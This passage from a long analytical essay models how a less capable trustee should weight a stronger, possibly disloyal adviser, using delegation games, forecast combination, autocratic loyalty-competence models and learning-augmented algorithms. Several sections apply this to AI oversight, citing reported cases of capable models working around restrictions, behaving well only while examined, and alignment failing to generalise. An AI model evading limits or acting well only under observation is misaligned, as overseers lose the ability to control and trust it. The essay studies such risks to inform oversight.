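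Dessein also finds that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, however, Marino finds that the veto is better for any feasible conflict if it makes the agent drop poor projects he would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are common enough. The disagreement is about how the adviser reacts, which the limits of 2.6 and 14.3 leave out because they hold his behaviour fixed. A veto that deters bad proposals may be worth having even if the trustee rarely uses it.

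Consulting the loyal judge can affect what the competent one says. Migrow, Park and Squintani find that a leader with two advisers may drop the aligned but less informed one to keep the better-informed one truthful. If the informed adviser's bias grows too large, the leader replaces him instead. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), the leader can also hand over the decision, but would do so only to whichever adviser ends up better informed.

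### Referring single cases

Authority can also change from case to case. The strong judge might decide most questions, while the weak judge decides those where the stakes are high or she is unusually confident.

A vote with a fixed weight doesn't reflect how confident the voter is in a particular case. Ben-Yashar and Danziger prove that weighted voting can always reproduce the best decision only if each person's evidence has two possible strengths, one for each answer. In one of their examples, the second person sometimes has strong evidence and sometimes none. When he has none, the first person should decide, but the second person's vote counts the same whether he knows the answer or is guessing. Letting people abstain solves the problem when their evidence has three possible strengths, and an adviser who abstains in effect refers the case to the trustee.

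Suppose an honest adviser is certain of 90 per cent of his answers and guesses the rest, so his skill is 0.95. If he passes the guesses to the trustee, who is right on 70 per cent of them, the family's accuracy rises to 97 per cent. An opposed adviser has little reason to pretend ignorance, because the trustee would usually decide those cases correctly. The family can therefore believe an admission of ignorance more readily than a claim of certainty.

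The trustee can also decide some cases herself. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should overrule the adviser when her confidence exceeds his effective reliability of 86 per cent. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure on a quarter of all proposals, and the adviser is as reliable on those as on the rest. If her confidence is accurate, deciding those cases herself raises the family's accuracy from 86 per cent to 87. If she is right on only 70 per cent of them, the family's accuracy falls to 82 per cent.

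Garfagnini and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement, "conditional delegation", in which the decision-maker and a biased agent have separate evidence of equal quality. She decides alone when her own evidence is strong and hands the doubtful cases to the agent. Suppose, in their standard example, that good and bad projects are equally common and that she gains as much from a good one as she loses from a bad one. Solving their equations shows that she should hand over projects she thinks are 25 to 75 per cent likely to be good if the agent is unbiased. If he instead gains twice as much from a good project as he loses from a bad one, the range moves to 39 to 89 per cent, so on her own she rejects more projects and accepts fewer.

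The agent learns from the referral that she is unsure, and this makes him more careful. When both must approve, he can rely on her to stop some of the bad projects. In this example, he would then vote for any project with at least a 17 per cent chance of being good on his own evidence, compared with a cutoff of 22 per cent when she refers cases to him. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that referral is better than requiring both to approve. They also show that she does as well as under referral if she keeps the decision and asks him for a simple yes or no, and better still if he can give more than two answers, such as no, perhaps and yes.

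High stakes don't by themselves justify letting the weaker judge decide alone. If potential losses and gains both grow a hundredfold, the family should still follow whoever is more likely to be right. Higher stakes matter when losses grow faster than gains, or when a dishonest adviser becomes more tempted to cheat. In those cases, the trustee should usually have a veto rather than the whole decision.

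Suppose a good proposal always gains £10,000. Of every hundred proposals, 70 would lose £10,000 if bad, 25 would lose £50,000 and 5 would lose £200,000. Under the earlier limits, the adviser should decide the first group, the trustee and the adviser should both have to approve the second, and the family should refuse the third. If the trustee decided the 25 middle proposals alone, the family would lose £100,000 on them on average. If both had to approve them, it would gain £49,000 on average.

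| Arrangement | Average gain per hundred proposals |
|---|---|
| Adviser decides everything | £224,000 |
| Both must approve everything | £239,000 |
| Someone reliable sorts the cases by possible loss | £301,000 |
| Adviser sorts them, and calls them all routine if he is opposed | £212,000 |

The sorter needs to know how large a loss a proposal could cause and how reliable each judge is on proposals of that kind, but doesn't need to know whether the proposal is good. The sorter must also have no stake in which judge gets the case.

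Letting the adviser sort the proposals is worse than having no referral. If he is honest, he sends the middle group to the trustee, who blocks some good proposals that he had judged correctly. If he is opposed, he labels everything routine, and the trustee never sees the proposals that could ruin the family, so she can't block them.

The family could instead set a written limit, for example by requiring both signatures on any proposal that could lose more than £26,000. The adviser might still understate the possible losses, but a loss estimate is easier to check than the merit of an investment. The trustee must pick which files to check herself, and if she opens one in ten of the supposedly routine ones at random, she has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 30 that an opposed adviser has mislabelled.

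## How the best weight changes as the capability gap widens

The *capability gap* is the difference in skill between the strong judge and the weak one. With the adviser at 0.95 and the trustee at 0.7, it is 25 percentage points. Suppose he keeps learning and she doesn't. The family can safely rely on him more every year only if nothing else about him changes. His mistakes may still overlap with hers, he may become able to do more damage, or he may become harder to keep loyal. The figures for these cases are illustrations, chosen to make the patterns visible.

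### When only the adviser's skill changes

If the family's trust in the adviser stays at 0.9 and the stakes don't change as he becomes more skilled, his log-odds weight rises towards its ceiling of 2.20.

| Adviser's skill | Capability gap (points) | Effective reliability | Weight | Chance that a wrong report is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 21% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 31% |
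| 0.90 | 20 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 25 | 0.86 | 1.82 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 29 | 0.892 | 2.11 | 92% |
| 1.00 | 30 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 100% |

When the two are equally skilled, the adviser deserves less than the trustee's weight of 0.85, because the family doubts his values but not hers. Once his skill passes the required 0.75, further improvement makes the decisions better but doesn't change who makes them.

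The last column changes much more than the weight does. When the adviser is wrong about a proposal, he probably misread it if he is no more skilled than the trustee. If his skill is 0.99, he almost certainly misled the family on purpose. The same mistake should therefore make them far more suspicious of an expert than of a beginner.

The gap can also widen because the trustee falls behind. Suppose new financial products reduce her skill to 0.55 while the adviser's effective reliability stays at 0.86. His weight stays at 1.82 because it depends only on his own reliability. But her weight drops from 0.85 to 0.20, and he is now right in 83 per cent of their disagreements, up from 72. The range of losses that justifies her veto also shrinks, from 2.6–14.3 times the gain on a good investment to 5.0–7.5 times.

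All of this assumes that trust stays fixed as skill rises and that the judges' errors are independent. The second assumption matters more when the judges give numerical answers.

### When their estimates share mistakes

As before, the trustee values the house at £400,000 and the adviser values it at £500,000. Suppose her valuations are typically £40,000 out, and her errors have a 0.8 correlation with his honest ones. His slant is typically £10,000 and unrelated to either set of errors. The table shows what the Bates and Granger formula gives as his honest errors shrink, with the slant added to his variance.

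| Adviser's typical honest error | Trustee's best share | Combined valuation | Typical error of the combination | Typical error of the adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | 0.57 | £443,000 | £38,200 | £41,200 |
| £30,000 | 0.06 | £494,000 | £31,600 | £31,600 |
| £20,000 | −0.17 | £517,000 | £21,800 | £22,400 |
| £10,000 | −0.10 | £510,000 | £13,700 | £14,100 |
| £2,000 | 0.03 | £497,000 | £10,100 | £10,200 |
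| £0 | 0.06 | £494,000 | £9,700 | £10,000 |

The trustee's share falls below zero and then comes back. Its sign is the sign of

S² + τ² − ρWS,

with the symbols as before. This is the variance of his total error minus the covariance between his errors and hers.

When his honest error halves, S² falls to a quarter but the covariance only halves. In units of £20,000, his variance is 4.25 and the covariance 3.2 when his honest error is £40,000. When it is £20,000, they are 1.25 and 1.6. The covariance then exceeds his variance, so the trustee's share is negative. Her valuation now tends to err in the same direction as his, but by more. Radchenko and colleagues rewrite such a combination as the stronger estimate plus a fraction of its distance from the weaker one, which here is £500,000 plus 17 per cent of the £100,000 between them.

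If he keeps improving, he eventually has almost no honest error left for her to exaggerate. When it is down to £2,000, his variance is 0.26, nearly all of it from slant, and the covariance is 0.16. Since she doesn't share his slant, her valuation is again a small independent check on it. Her share is negative only while his honest error is between about £3,500 and £28,500. In general, her share can be negative only if ρ > 2τ/W, so here it would never be negative if the correlation were 0.5 or less.

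In every row after the first, the best combination improves on the adviser alone by less than £600, so the family would lose little by setting the trustee's share to zero.

Her share becomes positive again only if his slant shrinks more slowly than his honest error. If the slant were always half the size of his honest error, her share would be −4 per cent when that error was £2,000, and would then rise towards zero but stay negative. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives some evidence on which kind of error shrinks more slowly. It divides AI models' errors into bias, a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance, a tendency to answer inconsistently. As models became more capable, the proportion of error due to variance changed differently depending on the difficulty of the task. In an artificial environment, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew, which is the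 opposite of the pattern in the family's table. However, bias in this sense also includes consistent misunderstandings, so it is only a rough measure of slant.

Whether the trustee's share falls below zero depends on the correlation staying at 0.8. That is plausible if the adviser eliminates shared and unshared mistakes at the same rate. But he might improve mainly by learning to see through the news stories that mislead both him and the trustee. If the correlation fell in proportion to his honest error, to 0.4 at £20,000 and 0.2 at £10,000, the trustee's share would decline steadily from 57 per cent to 6 per cent and never become negative.

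### When a more skilled adviser can do more harm

An adviser who manages money can do more with it as he becomes more skilled, whichever side he is on. Suppose the family puts a share c of the fund under his control. If he is loyal, this gains them Gc, and if he is disloyal it costs them Hc. With trust t, the expected benefit is

c × (tG − (1 − t)H).

The expression in brackets doesn't depend on c, so the family should hand over everything if it is positive and nothing if it is negative. It is positive when

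t / (1 − t) > H / G.

If the family is 90% confident that the adviser is loyal, it should give him the whole fund when the possible harm is less than nine times the possible gain. If greater skill doubles both the gain and the harm, the decision doesn't change. But suppose harm grows faster than gain, so that an adviser who could gain g if loyal could do g² of harm if disloyal. He should then control the whole fund while g is below 9 and none of it above 9, so a slight increase in skill at that point would remove all his control.

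Such a sudden switch is a product of the straight lines. Harm is more likely to grow faster than control. If the family lost a tenth of the fund, they might give up a holiday, but if they lost all of it they might have to sell the house. An adviser who runs every account also keeps the records that would expose him. Suppose, then, that the harm is Hc²/2, so each further slice of control is more dangerous than the last. The expected benefit is now tGc − (1 − t)Hc²/2, and setting its derivative to zero gives

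best share = tG / ((1 − t)H),

or the whole fund if this comes to more than 1. With G = g, H = g² and a trust of 0.9, the best share stays at 100 per cent until g = 9 and then falls as 9/g.

| What a loyal adviser could gain (g) | Best share of control | Expected benefit at the best share | Expected benefit if he controls everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 100% | 4.05 | 4.05 |
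| 12 | 75% | 4.05 | 3.60 |
| 18 | 50% | 4.05 | 0 |
| 36 | 25% | 4.05 | −32.40 |

Beyond g = 9, the family gains nothing as the adviser improves further. It cuts his share of the weight just fast enough to keep his total power constant, so the good and the harm he could do both stay the same. If the family kept giving him all the weight, it would be no better off by g = 18 than with no adviser, and much worse off soon after.

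The adviser's best share falls only because harm grows faster than gain as his skill rises. If both grew in proportion to g, he should keep the whole fund however skilled he became. If harm grew as g to the power 1.5, his best share would start to fall only at g = 81. Nobody knows the right power for a real adviser, and it probably differs between a pension fund and a cash account.

Anthropic met a version of this problem with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In an April 2026 risk report, it described the model as apparently the best aligned it had released ("aligned" means roughly that a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions). The system card, which describes the model and its tests, added that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any the company had released, according to passages quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

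The Institute for Security and Technology explains in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. It quotes Anthropic's comparison with mountain guides, in which a careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because people follow a good guide up harder mountains.

The same thing can happen with the trustee's adviser. Suppose he controls the whole fund, and the family's trust in him rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while g doubles from 9 to 18. The chance that he is disloyal halves, but the harm he could do quadruples, so the expected harm doubles from 4.05 to 8.1. He should still control the whole fund, because the expected gain has risen from 8.1 to 17.1. A larger risk is not in itself a reason to reduce someone's control. But if g rose to 38 with trust still at 0.95, his best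 share would fall to half.

The formula also assumes that the family can enforce the share it chooses. An adviser who can get round a 25 per cent limit has more than 25 per cent of the control, and the skill that makes a limit necessary may also make it hard to enforce. Anthropic's risk report notes that Mythos Preview's ability in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions.

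### When trust falls as skill rises

Suppose now that better advisers are less likely to be loyal. As an illustration, let trust fall with skill according to

t = 1.4 − 0.7q

for skills of 0.7 and above, and let the trustee be right 71 per cent of the time.

| Adviser's skill (q) | Trust (t) | Effective reliability | Whom to follow in a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.910 | 66.4% | trustee |
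| 0.80 | 0.840 | 70.4% | trustee |
| 0.85 | 0.805 | 71.4% | adviser |
| 0.90 | 0.770 | 71.6% | adviser |
| 0.95 | 0.735 | 71.2% | adviser |
| 1.00 | 0.700 | 70.0% | trustee |

Substituting this trust into the formula for effective reliability gives r = −0.4 + 2.5q − 1.4q². This exceeds 0.71 only when q is between about 0.83 and 0.96, because an adviser below that range knows too little and one above it is too likely to be disloyal.

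The example is sensitive to the trustee's accuracy, because even the best adviser on this line improves on her by less than one percentage point. If the trustee were right 70 per cent of the time, the family should follow any adviser with a skill between 0.79 and 1, but if she were right 72 per cent of the time, it should follow none of them. A more useful general condition is that a small increase in skill raises reliability only if trust falls by less than (2t − 1)/(2q − 1) points for each point of skill. This limit is 0.89 for the family's usual adviser. An adviser with a skill of 0.99 needs a trust above about 0.867 to be more reliable than one with a skill of 0.95 and a trust of 0.9.

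Trust might fall in this way even if clever people don't have worse characters, because a competent minister can better tell when a plot against the ruler will succeed. Egorov and Sonin gave this explanation in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

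Suppose an enemy offers a minister a bribe to betray his ruler. If he stays loyal, he keeps his wage. If he betrays the ruler and the enemy proves too weak to win, he gets nothing. He therefore changes sides only if the bribe, multiplied by the chance that the enemy is strong, exceeds the wage.

Suppose the minister's wage is 1 and the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. The minister recognises every strong enemy but mistakes a weak one for a strong one with a probability of 1 minus his competence. If his competence is 0.2, an enemy that looks strong to him has a 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 56 per cent, chance of being strong, so it would take a bribe of 1.8 to make betrayal worthwhile. If his competence is 1, he is certain, and any bribe above 1.0 is enough. The less competent minister is more loyal because he is less able to tell whether betrayal would benefit him. Egorov and Sonin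 conclude that rulers give up some competence to get loyalty, and that the most vulnerable rulers give up the most.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, develop the idea in a model where the minister can make both kinds of mistake. The ruler needs to know whether her regime is vulnerable, because the safe policy is expensive and she wants to use it only when necessary. Her minister's information is right with probability k, his competence, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The opposition may have offered him a reward that she can't see, and he betrays her by telling her she is safe when his information is that she isn't. If she survives, she finds out and punishes him. With v as the chance that the regime is vulnerable, the reward needed to turn him is

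wage + ((1 − v)(1 − k) / (vk)) × (wage + punishment).

This falls as k rises. The effect on the ruler's danger is less simple, because a more competent minister misses fewer threats but hides more of those he sees. Suppose the wage is 1, the punishment is 4 and the regime is vulnerable half the time. Suppose also that the rewards on offer follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, so that many are small and a few are large. Egorov and Sonin's formulas then give these figures.

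| Minister's competence | Reward needed to turn him | Chance he hides a threat he sees | Chance the ruler falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 21% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 46% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 61% | 30% |

In this illustration the ruler is safest with a minister whose competence is about 0.7, and a perfectly informed minister is more dangerous than one who is only guessing. She may still want someone better than 0.7, because competent ministers call for expensive precautions less often. Egorov and Sonin prove that a ruler chooses a more competent minister when precautions cost more, and a less competent one when she has more to lose by falling. A ruler who has executed her opponents can expect to be executed if she falls, so she surrounds herself with people who can't warn her of her mistakes. Egorov and Sonin blame disasters such as the invasion of Ukraine on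 this kind of incompetence rather than on treason.

In the 2026 model, a minister's sympathy for the opposition is unrelated to his competence. Trust still falls as competence rises, because trust in the two-judge problem covers what a judge reports as well as what it values. The trustee's adviser may be no greedier than a novice but cheat more often because he can tell when nobody will notice. Egorov and Sonin cite five studies from 2015 to 2024 as confirming the trade-off between loyalty and competence in different settings.

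Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result by considering what happens to subordinates after a dictator falls. They may find work under the next one, and in the model less competent subordinates are more loyal. Dictators who care about economic performance therefore hire more competent people and have shorter tenures. Dictators hire incompetent people more often when they gain less from competence or put more weight on the future. A financial adviser who could easily find other clients likewise has less to lose if this family dismisses him.

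Neither mechanism makes the least competent person the best choice. Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja study agents who might seize power themselves. In their abstract for the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* session (2026), they report that rulers who govern through agents choose people who are neither too competent nor too incompetent. Gehlbach's example is Stalin's choice of Molotov, who was less competent than Trotsky. More competent rulers are willing to take more competent agents, as Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, because they can expect to win a contest for power.

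That last result differs from the family's example, where a small rise in the trustee's skill made the adviser useless. In that example, her skill had no effect on his loyalty. If a better trustee were also more likely to catch him cheating, she could rely on a more skilled adviser, because his trustworthiness would fall more slowly as his skill rose.

Loyalty also depends on what a traitor would face after succeeding. In the model in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), soldiers who overthrow the government must then defeat its foreign enemy themselves, so a stronger enemy makes them more loyal. McMahon and Slantchev therefore criticise the usual argument that an army strong enough to protect the state must threaten it. According to Egorov and Sonin, the ruler in this model appoints the most competent general and controls him by underfunding the army. The family's equivalent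 would be to hire the best adviser and limit how much of the fund he manages.

### Whether skill could make a judge more trustworthy

Some of the doubt about a judge's values may be doubt about whether it understands what people want. A novice adviser might put a family's school fees into volatile shares because he didn't understand when they were due. He would seem indifferent to the family's interests, but more experience would correct the mistake. If most untrustworthy advice came from such misunderstandings, judges would become more trustworthy as they became more skilled.

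*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* rejects a related intuition about AI, held by many people, that a model acting on human values in training will keep doing so elsewhere, and will do so more dependably as models become more capable. Training favours simple solutions, which helps a model that acts intelligently in training do the same in new situations, but the essay argues that this does much less to preserve good values. Its main concern is that an AI system could understand perfectly what its supervisors want and still want something else, rather than that it will be confused about this.

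Nate Soares similarly argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise better than alignment. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond the situations it was trained in. If its good behaviour doesn't extend as far, people's trust in it should fall just when its skill becomes most useful. This is a forecast about how training works, and it doesn't follow from the political models, in which the minister's values never change.

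The two sides disagree mainly about what the doubt consists of. Suppose half of the family's 10 per cent doubt about the adviser is that he misunderstands their needs, and half is that he would cheat them for commission. If raising his skill from 0.95 to 0.99 removed the first doubt and left the second unchanged, trust would rise to 0.95 and his effective reliability would rise from 0.86 to 0.941. If it instead left the first unchanged and doubled the second, trust would fall to 0.85 and his reliability to 0.843, so his advice would be worse than before even though he had eliminated four fifths of his honest mistakes.

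Tests of successive AI models don't show them becoming steadily more or less trustworthy. In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model. In June, it reported that the newer Mythos 5 did slightly worse in tests of behaviour, though better than most earlier Claude models. When it released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The two models had the strongest overall cybersecurity skills of any it had released, but Anthropic attributed the higher rating to its own increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

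These models differ in training as well as skill, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of skill on trustworthiness. The tests also measure how a model behaves while its developers examine it, and a judge that can recognize when betrayal would benefit it could behave well then and badly later. Experiments in which weak supervisors train stronger models can vary the gap more deliberately, but anyone who relies on a strong judge outside the laboratory has to choose a weight without knowing whether the judge is becoming more or less trustworthy.

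## Choosing a weight without a probability of trust

Every weight so far has depended on t, the family's trust in the adviser, which they put at 0.9. But suppose they have only just met him, have no record of his advice and can't find out who pays him. Any figure between 0.5 and 0.99 would be a guess. The guess matters because if t is below 0.7, they shouldn't follow even an infallible adviser.

Computer scientists have the same problem with machine-learning forecasts, which are often very accurate but occasionally badly wrong. Since about 2018, they have worked on ways to use such forecasts without specifying how likely they are to be wrong, in a field called "algorithms with predictions" or "learning-augmented algorithms". They start with a safe method that performs tolerably without advice, add a predictor that may be arbitrarily bad, and choose how much to rely on the predictor rather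 than the safe method. The safe method corresponds to the weak judge, and the predictor to the strong one.

Two numbers describe each setting. *Consistency* is how well the combination performs when the advice is perfect, and *robustness* is how well it performs when the advice is as bad as possible.

Suppose the family settles its splits by drawing lots between the adviser and the trustee, who is right 70 per cent of the time. If the adviser wins every draw, the family is right on 100 per cent of questions when he is always right and on none when he is always wrong. If he wins half the draws, the figures are 85 and 35 per cent. If he never wins, both are 70 per cent. Each percentage point of consistency gained therefore means losing 2.33 points of robustness, which equals the trustee's odds of being right. A family that knew t would accept that trade only if the odds of the adviser's loyalty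 were better than 7 to 3. A family that doesn't know t can still see how much robustness it gives up for each gain in consistency.

### Renting or buying skis

The field's standard example is a skier who can rent skis for £1 a day or buy them for £100, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. With hindsight, she would rent throughout a season of fewer than 100 days and buy on the first day of a longer one. Without a forecast, her best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. At worst she pays £199 when she could have paid £100, so she always pays less than twice the lowest possible amount.

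Now someone forecasts how many days she will ski. If she trusts the forecast completely, she buys at once when it is 100 days or more, and otherwise rents for as long as she skis. If the forecast is right, she spends as little as possible. If it is fewer than 100 days and she skis for 1,000, she pays £1,000 instead of £100, and she would lose even more over a longer season.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 paper, limits the damage from a wrong forecast with a setting λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys on day 100λ. If it is for a short one, she buys on day 100/λ if the season lasts that long. She pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible amount if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that amount however wrong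 it is.

| λ | Day she buys after a long forecast | Day she buys after a short forecast | Limit if the forecast is right | Limit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 125 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

With λ = 0.5 and a forecast of a long season, she rents for 49 days and buys the skis on day 50, for a total of £149. If the season lasts 100 days or more, buying on day 1 would have cost £100, so she pays 1.49 times the minimum. In the worst case, the season ends on day 50, when renting throughout would have cost £50, and she pays 2.98 times that. After a forecast of a short season, the worst case is a season that reaches day 200. She then pays £199 in rent and £100 for the skis, which is 2.99 times the minimum of £100.

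Lowering λ to 0.1 saves her £40 in a long season that the forecaster predicted correctly, but raises the limit on a wrong forecast from 3 to 11. Wei and Zhang later proved that, when skis are expensive compared with a day's rent, no fixed plan can lower either limit without raising the other. Choosing the purchase day at random does better on average. With λ = 0.5 and expensive skis, Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule has limits of about 1.27 for a correct forecast and 2.54 for a wrong one.

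Choosing at random between fully trusting the forecast and following the safe plan doesn't work here. In their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a mixture has no worst-case limit if the trusting plan has none. Even if the skier fully trusts the forecast in only one season out of a hundred, a long enough season can push her average cost above any limit. Kumar and colleagues' rule avoids this because it always sets a date on which she will buy.

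Using the same trust setting for every forecast also makes the worst case worse than it needs to be. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, show that after a short forecast the skier has no reason to wait beyond day 100 to buy. Planning to buy then costs her nothing extra if the forecast is right, since the season will end first, and it keeps the worst case below 2. At λ = 0.1, this lowers the worst-case limit after a short forecast from 11 to 1.99.

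They find a similar improvement when a forecast only just exceeds the break-even point. If the forecast is 105 days, she can rent for all 105 and buy on day 106 if she is still skiing. She pays 1.05 times the least she could have paid if the forecast is right and at most 2.05 times if it is wrong, which beats the λ = 0.5 rule in both cases. So the skier shouldn't treat every forecast alike, even if she knows nothing about the forecaster's bias, because trusting some forecasts risks less money than trusting others.

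The conflict between trust and safety also depends on measuring cost as a ratio. In pounds, a skier who buys on any day up to day 100 overspends by at most £99, when the season ends that same day. Buying on day 50 instead of day 1 therefore doesn't reduce her largest possible loss, and it costs her £49 more whenever a long forecast is right. If she cares about how many pounds she overspends, she should buy at once after a long forecast and on day 100 after a short one. She then overspends by nothing if the forecast is right and by at most £99 if it is wrong, and no fixed plan without a forecast has a lower maximum. A ratio makes more sense for someone who faces problems of very different sizes, but a family with one budget should probably measure the loss in pounds.

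### When drawing lots is the best rule

In some problems no cleverer plan exists. Suppose the trust is selling a painting. A dealer offers £1,000 today, and the family must accept or refuse before it hears from a collector, who has a 1 per cent chance of paying £100,000 and will otherwise pay nothing. Someone who knew what the collector would pay would average £1,990. Without advice, the family averages £1,000 whether it accepts the dealer's offer or waits.

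The adviser now says whether the collector will buy. If the family always follows him and he is always right, it makes the full £1,990. If he is always wrong, it waits whenever the collector won't buy and sells to the dealer whenever the collector would have bought, so it makes £10 on average. Following him half the time gives £1,495 if he is always right and £505 if he is always wrong. The two figures add up to £2,000 in each case, and would under any other rule, so a rule that earns the family more from an honest adviser earns it that much less from an opposed one.

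This example, with pounds added as the currency, comes from the proof in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi, 2026). A "prophet inequality" compares a seller who must answer each offer as it arrives with a prophet who sees them all in advance. If the seller knows the odds of each offer but has no forecast, the best guarantee is half the prophet's average. Brüstle and colleagues prove that when forecasts can be wrong in any way, consistency and robustness, both measured as shares of the prophet's average, can't add up to more than 1.

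The seller can reach that limit by following the forecast with some probability and otherwise using a safe rule that guarantees half of the prophet's average. To guarantee 20 per cent of that average, she follows the forecast with 60 per cent probability, and she gets 80 per cent if the forecast is right.

These guarantees give a seller no reason to use a mixture if she knows the chance that the forecaster is right and assumes he is otherwise as harmful as possible. She should always follow the forecast if that chance is above one half and never if it is below. Dworczak and Smolin's rule for true-or-false questions has the same threshold. Drawing lots gives up some average performance in return for a guarantee, so it appeals mainly to someone who doesn't trust her own estimate of t.

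The result changes if the adviser can understate the highest offer to come but can't exaggerate it, perhaps because he has to produce a signed bid. Brüstle and colleagues' seller then takes the first offer that is at least as high as both the forecast and a minimum she has calculated from the odds. She is still sure of half the prophet's average, and gets three quarters if the forecast is exact. Drawing lots could not improve on one half without giving up some of the guarantee.

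The paper also proves that no rule that guarantees one half can promise more than three quarters when the forecast is exact. A seller who knew the forecast was exact could get everything, so a seller who doesn't know how good the adviser is can lose a quarter of the prize.

Some problems have no trade-off between what is guaranteed when a forecast is right and when it is wrong. Brüstle and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kehne and Kesselheim on a seller whose offers are drawn independently from the same distribution, and who has a forecast of that distribution. She can guarantee herself about 37 per cent of the prophet's average if the forecast is wrong and 74.5 per cent if it is right. An earlier method reached 74.5 per cent only by guaranteeing less when the forecast was wrong.

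### Blending two actions

In a control problem, the trust setting can be a weight in the ordinary sense. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, study a controller that keeps a system close to a target while outside forces disturb it. One of their examples is a robot following a path it can't see in advance. At each step, the controller could act as if the forecasts of the disturbances were correct, or ignore them. "λ-confident control" does something in between:

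action = λ × (action that trusts the forecast) + (1 − λ) × (action that ignores it)

Here a larger λ means more trust, the reverse of the skiing rule. If the wheel would turn 10 degrees with full trust and stay still with no trust, it turns 7 degrees when λ is 0.7.

The system's costs grow with the square of its errors, which favours a blend. In Li, Yang and colleagues' guarantee, the loss from underusing a good forecast is proportional to (1 − λ)² and the loss from following a bad one to λ². With λ = 0.8, the first falls to 4 per cent of what it would be if the controller ignored the forecast, while the second is still 64 per cent of what it would be under full trust. Let A be the loss from ignoring a perfect forecast and F the loss from fully trusting the forecast it actually has. The setting that minimises the sum of the two parts is

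λ = A / (A + F)

This has the same form as the Bates and Granger share for two house valuations with independent errors. If ignoring good forecasts would do four times as much harm as trusting these, λ should be 0.8. But the controller doesn't know F in advance, so it has to choose λ without F or learn it from experience.

The guarantee also assumes a limit on how large a forecast can be. If an adviser can name any number, he can move an average as far as he likes, even with a small share of the weight. A family that averages valuations should therefore cap how far the adviser's valuation can be from the trustee's.

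Li, Yang and colleagues also describe a rule that trusts the forecasts until their total error passes a threshold, then ignores them permanently. With a low enough threshold, the rule has perfect consistency, and over a long run its robustness is almost as good as that of the best method without forecasts. But it would abandon a very good forecaster after one small error. They conclude that a rule can score well on both measures and still be poor, because neither measure covers forecasts that are good but imperfect.

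Blending also works when the decision is how to divide a limited resource. *Competitive Algorithms for Online Knapsack with Succinct Predictions* (Daneshvaramoli, Karisani and colleagues, 2024) studies how to fill a knapsack when items arrive one at a time and someone must decide immediately how much of each to take. Its method runs a forecast-based rule and a safe rule side by side and takes a weighted average of the amounts they choose, so in effect each rule fills its own part of the knapsack. If the most valuable items are worth 1,000 times as much per kilo as the least valuable, equal weights guarantee a quarter of the best possible total value when the forecast is right and about a sixteenth however wrong it is. The safe rule alone guarantees about an eighth.

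The weight here is a share of control. Daneshvaramoli and colleagues prove that the blend is close to the best possible trade-off, which they call surprising because combinations of two methods seldom are. In *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026), the controller instead takes the safest action that still preserves the promised performance if the advice is right.

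### Guarantees or probabilities

A Bayesian would tell the family to make its best estimate of t, compute the effective reliability from it, and act on the result. Kumar and colleagues assume nothing about the predictor, so their guarantee can't fail because someone misjudged it. The two approaches disagree about whether it is worse to rely on a wrong estimate of t or to ignore a good one.

The objection to the Bayesian method is that a made-up probability hides ignorance. The formula for r treats a trust of 0.9 the same way whether it comes from a hundred audited decisions or from a favorable impression. Li, Yang and colleagues make a related point about AI tools that don't indicate how uncertain their forecasts are. Users can't tell whether the forecasts are accurate, and the results can be catastrophic if they aren't.

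The objection to the worst-case method is that it ignores what people know. The family may know that the adviser earns a flat fee or has served a neighbour well for twenty years, but neither fact changes a guarantee that holds for every possible adviser. Li, Christianson and Li call the usual measures "overly conservative", though they object only to taking the worst case over all forecasts, including ones the decision-maker hasn't received. They still plan for the worst season that could follow the forecast she has.

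Choosing λ doesn't entirely avoid probabilities either. Suppose a forecast of a long ski season is right with probability t and otherwise does as much harm as possible. The average of the two limits is 1 + tλ + (1 − t)/λ, which is smallest when

λ = √((1 − t) / t)

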